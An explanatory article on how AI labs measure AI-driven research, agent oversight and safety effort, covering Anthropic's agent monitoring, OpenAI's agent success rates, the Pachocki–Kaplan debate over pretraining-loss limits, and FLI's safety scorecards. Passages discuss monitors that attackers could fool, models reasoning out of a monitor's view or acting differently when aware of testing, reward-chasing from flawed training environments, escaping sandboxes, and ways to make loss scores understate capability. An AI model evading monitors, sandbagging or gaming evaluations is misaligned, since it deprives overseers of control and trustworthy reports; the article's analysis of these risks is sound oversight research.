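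The 26% also depends on how Anthropic divides and weights its work. Suppose a project has nine programming tasks, all led by Claude, and one decision about what to build next, made by a person. If all ten items are weighted equally, Claude counts as leading 90% of the project, even though the decision mattered most.

The records could also bias the ratings, because agents log nearly everything they do, while a researcher may reject a bad idea without writing anything down. A model that reads those records could easily give AI too much credit. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that companies lack standard methods and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. Anthropic could reduce that risk by asking people to rate a sample of the same work and publishing how often they agreed with the models.

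### How well people oversee the agents

Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* describes the three parts of the second measurement. Coverage is the share of agent activity that the company monitors, latency is how long it takes for a review to happen, and the escalation rate is how often monitoring flags something for closer attention.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Monitoring coverage there was 100%, because an automated monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. A second system reviews their activity afterwards and can look for problems that develop gradually or involve several agents.

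Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the first monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. Each week, the second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases went to people. The system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so it must process 50 to 100 million a week. If each case is a single transcript, people see no more than about one in a million.

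Humans could not read 100 million transcripts, so some filtering is unavoidable. But a low blocking rate could mean either that the agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor misses much of what they try. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already found that an attacker could disable or fool the monitoring at the companies it studied. Anthropic's figures would be more informative if the company also published a detection rate, which it could estimate by planting harmful actions in the data and counting how many the monitor caught.

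### How much computing power goes to safety

Anthropic's third measurement shows how the company divides the computing power it uses for AI research and development. In a sample week, from 13 to 20 July, about 6% went to safety work. Counting only research that AI itself carried out, the safety share was about 12%.

Anthropic called these figures conservative. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reported that the company counted computing power as capabilities work when it advanced safety and capabilities equally. Anthropic also cautioned that computing power is an imperfect measure of a company's attention to safety, because some safety research takes a lot of human work but relatively few chips.

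A single week is a weak basis for either figure. If safety research uses 6 of 100 units of computing power one week, and a new training run adds 50 units the next, the safety share falls to 4% even though the safety work hasn't changed. An average over several months would be much harder to distort, whether by accident or by choosing a favourable week.

Anthropic included this measurement partly because computing power is one of the easiest inputs to verify, which could make it useful in an agreement to slow development. Outsiders could confirm how many chips a company ran, but to confirm the 6%, they would also have to examine the experiments and agree on which ones counted as safety research.

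### What OpenAI and Google have released

OpenAI has published more about whether its agents succeed at the work researchers give them. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of real tasks, grouped by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Agents still often needed help with longer work. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

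An update on 18 November estimated how often agents completed tasks on their own. According to OpenAI, the rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The results varied widely by type of work.

| Type of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
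| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that better models may not account for the whole rise in the success rate, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. Researchers who learn what agents do well may delegate more of that work, which raises the success rate. But as researchers come to trust agents, they may also hand over harder problems, and the success rate would then understate the improvement.

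In October, OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, up from 0.5 in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures show how heavily researchers rely on agents but are weak evidence of progress, since an agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds to both.

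OpenAI came closer to measuring what the agents are worth when it asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress, losing 40% of labour cuts the pace to about 76% of its previous level (0.6^0.55), and losing 30% of compute cuts it to about 85% (0.7^0.45). The staff therefore value the agents as if they made research about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. This is a rough calculation from hypothetical choices, but the result is far below the 12-fold gain in personal productivity that Anthropic's staff reported in Slack polls.

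OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas for its new models had come from. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety still attributed every idea they named to people.

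OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year Epoch AI measured from late 2024, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17% faster, much less than the near-doubling METR estimated at Anthropic, though the periods and models differ.

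Google DeepMind published a chart of success by task length when it released Gemini Argon. It resembles OpenAI's chart but covers only one period, so it can't show change over time.

### Whether real tasks reveal much shorter horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the data from OpenAI and Google to criticize benchmarks more widely. He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Projections on METR's scale were 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure, which implies benchmark horizons of about nine and six hours. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. He concluded that forecasts of imminent superintelligence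 rely on charts that badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

The human times are probably the largest obstacle to this comparison. METR times people who are new to a project, and in its small test they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the codebase, a 16-minute task could take one of METR's contractors between 80 minutes and almost five hours. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to about two- to sevenfold. Naam accepts that expertise could account for up to a tenfold difference, but argues that the gaps are too large for expertise to explain fully.

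The scoring also differs. METR uses automatic tests, which may accept work that a colleague would send back. OpenAI uses a classifier to score requests that researchers wrote for their own purposes, often without a clear test of success. Handling vague requests and producing usable work are part of a researcher's job, so some of the remaining gap reflects a real weakness of the agents.

The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also uncertain, because he projects time horizons from capability scores, counting one doubling for every five index points. METR had not measured a nine-hour horizon at 80% success. The highest METR figure he cites at that success rate is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

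Naam's result also depends on the success rate he chose. OpenAI's October figures, 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, allow a rough check with METR's logistic curve. If the tasks are counted as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints), the log-odds of success are −0.16 and −0.62, so each doubling of task length lowers them by 0.46. The curve reaches 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes, which happens to match Naam's adjusted figure.

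METR's strictest estimate of the 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored four points higher on Epoch's index, and that would put its horizon at about 19 hours. This is about nine times the 50% horizon from OpenAI's real tasks. METR's slower human times alone could explain the gap.

The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes at 50% success and 13 minutes at 80%.

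| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely grew, as Naam found for a shorter period. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. METR's benchmark horizon doubles in 3.6 to 4.3 months on recent estimates, so growth on real tasks was slower, but not dramatically. Each of these curves is based on only two points and is extrapolated to tasks much shorter than the two-hour tasks that supplied them. Naam's 80% figures deserve more weight than these because he used OpenAI's fuller monthly data.

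Naam is right that a nine-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean a company can hand an agent a day's research and expect a good result 80% of the time. A November test by Epoch AI supports him. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam's evidence that benchmarks also exaggerate the pace of improvement is weaker, because that result depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success level.

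### Who checks the figures

Anthropic published its first set of measurements without an outside check. The company chose the categories, selected the records and supplied the models that rated them. It plans to have outside evaluators monitor the measurements from inside the company, starting with the consulting firm Accenture, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

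OpenAI's figures have the same weakness. In September the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of creating an "automated research intern" by that month. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Both can be true because people can direct and correct an intern, but they show how much discretion a company has when it both defines a milestone and decides whether it has reached it.

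Both companies published some unflattering figures. OpenAI disclosed that its agents failed at three-quarters of one important type of programming task, and Anthropic that safety received a small share of its computing power. The figures are probably most useful for following one company over time, if it keeps its methods the same. OpenAI revised its method between September and November, so the figures from its two reports don't form a single series.

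Comparing companies is harder because they measure different things. Anthropic's 26% is the share of all research work that Claude leads, while OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so a company could score high on one and low on the other. The safety figures can't be compared either, since OpenAI reports a 77% rise in documented staff time between January and September, and Anthropic reports a share of computing power for one week. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* records the pretraining loss of the company's models, and in September OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour. Naam credits OpenAI with setting the standard for openness and Google with starting to follow it, and has called on Anthropic and the other developers to release data of similar quality.

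Outside groups could also measure how much AI helps researchers without using a company's records. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

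Random assignment makes it unlikely that the faster group had better researchers or easier work, and nobody had to guess how much AI had helped. However, the pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. It also used one task with a clear numerical goal, the kind of work on which agents do best. If METR repeated the experiment with a range of tasks and each new generation of models, it could check whether the gains companies report also appear outside those companies.

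## Pretraining loss as a proposed common limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far they lower pretraining loss, a base model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. A base model has finished pretraining but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or solve problems. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and argued that loss alone would make a poor limit.

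### How loss is calculated

A base model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss depends only on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the test text, *p*₁ is the probability the model gave the first token, *p*₂ the second, and so on. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, which add up to −2.30. Dividing by three and removing the minus sign gives a loss of 0.77.

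Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or about 2.15 in this example. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. One divided by the perplexity is the typical probability the model gave to the right token, here about 46%. Pachocki calls the loss "log-perplexity".

Kaplan describes loss as a measure of how well a model compresses text. A compression program can store a likely token in fewer bits than an unlikely one, so it can store a text in less space if it uses a model that predicts the text better.

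### Pachocki's proposal

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's hard-to-predict abilities, and that later steps such as reinforcement learning mostly draw them out. OpenAI measures loss on a sample of its internal code that it keeps out of training, and Pachocki published the results for its models since GPT-3.5. The typical probabilities below assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

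| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |
| Expected next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear in the last range but does not know what they will be, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects alignment audits to work less well on models in that range, and he expects those models to detect more often that they are being tested.

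He proposed a series of limits that would combine loss with other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes out. PYMNTS noted that he did not name a first limit or a date.

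OpenAI was already close to the expected window. Its newest internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimated for METR that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February. At that rate, the company would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model and 0.68 after about four. Developers would have to agree quickly for the first limit to come before the window.

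Pachocki considers the matter urgent partly because he thinks AI systems could soon, possibly as early as 2027, contribute a burst of discoveries about pretraining itself, as they recently did in mathematics. He doubts that AI-assisted work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. A limit on loss would apply whether people or AI systems had found the improvement, so nobody would first have to determine how much of the research AI was doing.

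### Why loss is attractive as a common measure

Research teams have tracked loss for many years, and it still separates new models from old ones. By contrast, GPT-4 largely saturated the benchmarks that people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Loss is also easy to measure. A tester runs the model over a text once and records the probabilities, without writing tasks, timing experts on them, building a scaffold or deciding whether the model cheated.

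A company can measure loss during pretraining, so it could stop before crossing a limit. Most scores on agent tasks are available only after the company has trained the model to act. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can help forecast how strong a model will be.

Loss also has an advantage over training compute, the measure that current laws use. A more efficient training method lets a company build a stronger model without using more compute, but it would normally lower the loss. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations. On the day of Kaplan's reply, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer operations than that to train, and many had taken far fewer. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding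 the threshold in a single run, because training methods are improving quickly.

### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

OpenAI's post lists four problems. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their results are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It also misses improvements made outside pretraining, especially chain-of-thought reasoning. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because any text is partly unpredictable.

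The lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown, and it affects how much a given improvement matters. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if this floor were 0.60, but only about 17% if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor, while each small reduction brings a larger increase in intelligence. Equally spaced loss limits could therefore allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

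The lack of a direct link between loss and tasks matters just as much when choosing a limit. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. thezvi adds that lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics at 0.76, because many other aspects of the models were improving at the same time. No known danger is present at 0.70 but absent at 0.72, so any particular limit would be a precaution. A more basic limitation, which PYMNTS attributes to Google DeepMind researchers, is that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, since a model can be very good at predicting a common mistake.

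OpenAI's models show that capabilities can improve greatly with little change in pretraining loss. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on the curve, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Over the same period, METR's time horizon for OpenAI's models rose from minutes to about six hours. Most of that progress came from post-training and reasoning.

OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the curve does not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the curve would slightly understate the later model's improvement.

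### The sudden fall in 2026

Between 2022 and early 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.022 a year. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the published models and found that the later line was 7.1 times as steep as the earlier one. According to 机器之心, METR put the plausible range at about 4 to 10 times and noted that the capabilities index had not accelerated nearly as much. A given drop in loss therefore doesn't produce a fixed gain in capability.

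Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and less to automation, though he says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. The LessWrong user gw similarly argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it fixed the problem, could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity within a few months. gw criticises METR for leaving this explanation out.

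This is probably the best starting assumption, since Epoch AI had already estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It also means the recent rate may not last, because a company can catch up only once. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested instead that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

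### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's figures go back to Claude 1 in March 2023. 机器之心 lists them alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
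| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measures loss with its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. For example, Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's test, but this does not mean Fable 5.2 is three times as good.

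Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 by November, about twice that rate. This speedup is much smaller than OpenAI's sevenfold one, which supports gw's view that OpenAI's earlier pretraining progress was unusually slow. Even the doubling is uncertain, because it depends on comparing an internal model with released ones. Much of the speedup disappears if the internal models are left out.

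The three internal models provide better evidence about secrecy. By August, Anthropic had a model with almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, its strongest public model in early December. The November model, which Kaplan identifies as the most capable in use at the company, scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the index.

### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan first argues that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, and he uses OpenAI's own models to show it.

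| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do, but not the most. There is also evidence outside Anthropic's private benchmarks. Epoch AI's public index puts o3 above o1, at about 147 against 143, although their losses are nearly identical. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had raised a similar objection to laws that rely on the scale of pretraining, because companies were turning to reasoning methods instead.

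Pachocki could reply that stopping GPT-4.5 first would have been reasonable. It was not a reasoning model, so its score reflects only the capabilities OpenAI had elicited so far, while its lower loss suggests that the same reasoning training might have taken it further than o3. GPT-4.5 also scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which had a higher loss and also lacked that training. But this defence treats loss as a guide to a model's potential, so a regulator worried about what agents can do today would still need a test of the finished model.

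The second objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it should. Kaplan invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Developers usually want high scores, but under a limit they would benefit from seeming weak. 机器之心 lists several methods from his reply:

- changing how the size of the training adjustments shrinks near the end of pretraining
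- adding other goals to the training, or using a method that does not aim to predict the next token
- leaving a mismatch between the format of the test text and that of the training data

None of these has to weaken the model once reinforcement learning is complete. They also do almost no commercial harm, because neither customers nor employees care about the loss. Kaplan argues that a company could lower its score on a general capabilities index only by making a worse product or lying, and that auditors could more easily detect a lie.

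The contrast is probably less sharp than he suggests. A company could test a strong model with a poor scaffold or a low token limit, and its customers would never notice. Still, an auditor can check a suspicious benchmark result against how the model performs at work, and loss has no such everyday check.

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining could make AI more dangerous. Companies might apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller base models, or even move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one rewards a model can teach the model to chase scores or misbehave. Flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

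As evidence that larger base models are safer, Kaplan compared four models that went through post-training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the base models became larger and stronger. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was in a test and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also varies the base model and not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it gives little evidence about whether heavier reinforcement learning would make a given model worse, which is the risk his argument depends on.

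### Reasoning that monitors cannot read

The main danger of stronger pretraining, as Kaplan acknowledges, is that a model may reason without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found that models could complete more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss fell, and reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when told to.

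Kaplan replies that the models companies use as monitors can improve along with the models they monitor. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he expects these monitors to help catch specific misconduct, such as escaping an isolated environment or tampering with an evaluation. This answers only part of Pachocki's concern, because a better monitor can recognise a harmful action sooner but cannot read a plan that the model never wrote out. METR's confidence in monitoring earlier in 2026 depended on models needing to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, and lower loss reduces that need.

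Both men therefore identify a real risk. Heavy reinforcement learning may give a model worse goals, while stronger pretraining may make its goals harder to see. There is too little public evidence to show which effect is larger. A limit on only one stage of training would encourage companies to put more effort into the other.

### A combination of measures

Kaplan's alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds measurements of the finished model. Companies would track its general capability, using a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and test directly whether it can evade monitoring. They would also track how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people still are. Outside evaluators embedded in the companies would check the results on internal models. Kaplan also suggests pairing these measures with a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model for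 AI research, an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

This would cover more of the risk, but companies would still be hard to compare. Anthropic's index relies on private benchmarks. Anthropic also tested Claude models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 176.4 may be too low compared with Fable 5.2's 179.4. Neither Kaplan nor Pachocki has proposed a number at which companies would have to stop.

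The two proposals are closer than they might seem from the public argument. Pachocki never asked for a limit based on loss alone, and Kaplan supports sharing loss data. The two disagree mainly on whether loss should be the central measure or one warning sign among several.

### How others responded

Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Pachocki's post the most important thing the company had published in a while. But when it appeared, it was a proposal from one company, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* found no mention of another developer agreeing to it. Microsoft soon published its own result and promised to share more, and commentators called on Google to do the same.

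Several people outside the companies were more positive about the data than about the limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought loss was a natural measure to track and base limits on. A METR employee posting in a personal capacity was unsure that it was the right measure for pacing, but considered it much better than compute alone. The AI researcher Elvis Saravia was also pleased that Anthropic had followed OpenAI, but warned readers that loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning.

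Before Anthropic replied, Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, suspected that Anthropic had redacted similar figures from METR's assessment. He argued that such figures could not be so commercially sensitive, since OpenAI had chosen to publish. thezvi thought securities law might keep Anthropic silent until 14 December, after its share sale. Anthropic published ten days before that, which suggests that when a competitor goes first, companies can disclose more than they usually do.

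### What a common test would need

Microsoft has already shown that two companies can run the same test on their models. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code and got 0.819, close to the result for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was possible because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokeniser. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this a special case and suggested that companies might need to report bits per byte instead.

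Bits per byte removes the effect of the tokeniser by averaging over the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,200-byte file equally well, so that each model's negative logarithms add up to 240 over the whole file. If the first model's tokeniser cuts the file into 300 tokens and the second's cuts it into 240, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing 240 by ln 2, or 0.693, converts it to about 346 bits, and dividing that by 1,200 bytes gives both models the same score, about 0.29 bits per byte.

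The companies would also need a shared text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI can test its models on its own internal code, but its competitors could hardly accept a test whose contents OpenAI already knows. A test made only of code would also favour companies that train heavily on code. Pachocki acknowledges a version of this problem, that code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3. A mixture of code, science and ordinary writing would be fairer, but the companies would have to agree on how to weight each part.

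An independent tester could keep the text secret and measure each base model's loss on it. The tester would need access to the model before reinforcement learning, and a guarantee that the company's computers kept no copy of the text. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could fill this role. If the text leaked, the tester could replace it and keep the series continuous by testing older models on the new text, which would take little compute.

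Even with secrecy, a company could make its loss look worse. The tester could check for this by briefly training the base model on ordinary text in the test's format and measuring the loss again. An unusually large improvement would suggest that the first score understated the model's ability. The tester would also have to inspect the training records to see whether the company had moved text prediction into a later stage.

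The condition for lifting a limit would need to be as precise as the limit itself. "A successor to CoT monitors" does not specify how much hidden misconduct the new monitor must catch, or who decides whether it works. If these points were left open, one company could declare the milestone met and resume training while the others waited.

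## Scorecards that compare companies' safety practices

Scorecards grade how well companies manage AI risks. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, and campaigns for AI regulation.

### How FLI makes a grade

The Summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

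| Domain | Indicators | Example of what reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmark scores and handling of serious incidents |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether thresholds are measurable |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers |
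| Information sharing | 10 | Publication of the rules a model should follow |

FLI's staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 from companies' technical reports and policies, research papers, benchmark results and news coverage. They also sent each of the nine companies a 35-question survey about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as outside testing and internal use of models, and five answered. The staff then organized the evidence by indicator in grading sheets.

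Seven outside experts in AI and governance, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, read the sheets. Each reviewer gave the companies letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. Reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered and did not grade the indicators separately.

FLI converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the US scale, on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. It averages them in each domain and then averages the six domains. The published letters are consistent with rounding down. For example, Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because it falls just short of the 2.7 needed for a B−.

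The six domains count equally toward the overall score, so existential safety, the domain closest to loss of control, counts no more than current harms, which includes watermarking and user privacy. Someone interested in dangerous autonomy will learn more from the domain grades than from the overall grade.

### Results and changes since Winter 2025

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), appeared in December 2025 and covered eight of the same companies.

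| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Existential safety, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | D |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | F |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | F |
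| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 (F) | F |

Reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy for existential safety. These companies scored above the rest mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Some reviewers also doubted the main technical approaches, such as examining a model's internal activity or reading its chain of thought, arguing that "detection is not prevention". In the safety frameworks domain, reviewers criticised the leading companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause.

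OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the two editions, but its score dropped by only 0.03, and one passage of FLI's own report still gives it a C+. A change in the panel could easily have a larger effect, and two reviewers left and one joined between the editions. If FLI replaced one of three reviewers grading a domain with someone a full letter stricter, the domain score would fall by 0.33 and the overall score by almost 0.06.

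FLI also added two indicators to the current harms domain, on major safety incidents and military use of AI, and asked companies for more detail about their ties to outside evaluators. In Winter 2025, FLI required grades from at least three reviewers for a domain score, a condition it did not mention when describing the Summer method.

These changes are unlikely to explain the largest falls. xAI's overall score fell by 0.52 points, but the company already had an F in current harms, the domain with the new indicators. An F is any score below 0.7, so a further fall in that domain could have lowered its overall score by at most 0.12 points.

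### From evidence to grade: xAI and AI research

One indicator in the risk assessment domain is whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities before release. FLI's sheet divides these abilities into several areas, including autonomous AI research.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the entry on AI research lists four sets of tests, one of which used 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments. It also records OpenAI's conclusion that the model was below the "High" threshold. Google DeepMind used five of the seven RE-Bench tasks, leaving out the two that needed internet access. Anthropic relied on its capabilities index and on staff judgement. The entry is "Not Mentioned" for xAI's Grok 4.1 and for the models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, so more than half of the companies published no test of the ability that could most directly speed up AI development.

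xAI had published some other evidence. It had tested Grok 4.1 on biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and deception, and had tested dangerous abilities on versions without safeguards. But FLI found no human trials, no independent review of the tests and no details of outside testing before release. xAI paid researchers to report security flaws, but excluded problems with the model's behaviour.

In the reviewers' short grading guide, a D in risk assessment means fragmented tests that are weak at bringing out a model's abilities and have no external review, and an F means no credible assessment. One reviewer wrote that xAI's assessment had "gaping holes", including the lack of data on AI research. The panel's average grade for xAI was a D−, compared with a D in Winter 2025. The four other companies with no AI research tests got an F.

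The missing test clearly contributed to xAI's low grade, but nobody outside FLI can tell how much, because reviewers weighed six indicators together and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential. The grade was also somewhat out of date when it appeared, since xAI had already released Grok 4.3 by May.

### How much the reviewers agree

FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, which also hides disagreement among reviewers. Grades of D, D and D− average 0.9, and so do grades of C−, D and F. FLI would publish a D− in both cases, even though the reviewers nearly agreed in the first case but not in the second.

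In their comments, reviewers sometimes interpreted the same evidence differently. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had disclosed little about governance. Some reviewers found almost nothing to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Reviewers also applied the new indicator on military use unevenly. They explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans on military work, and xAI was seeking defence partnerships too.

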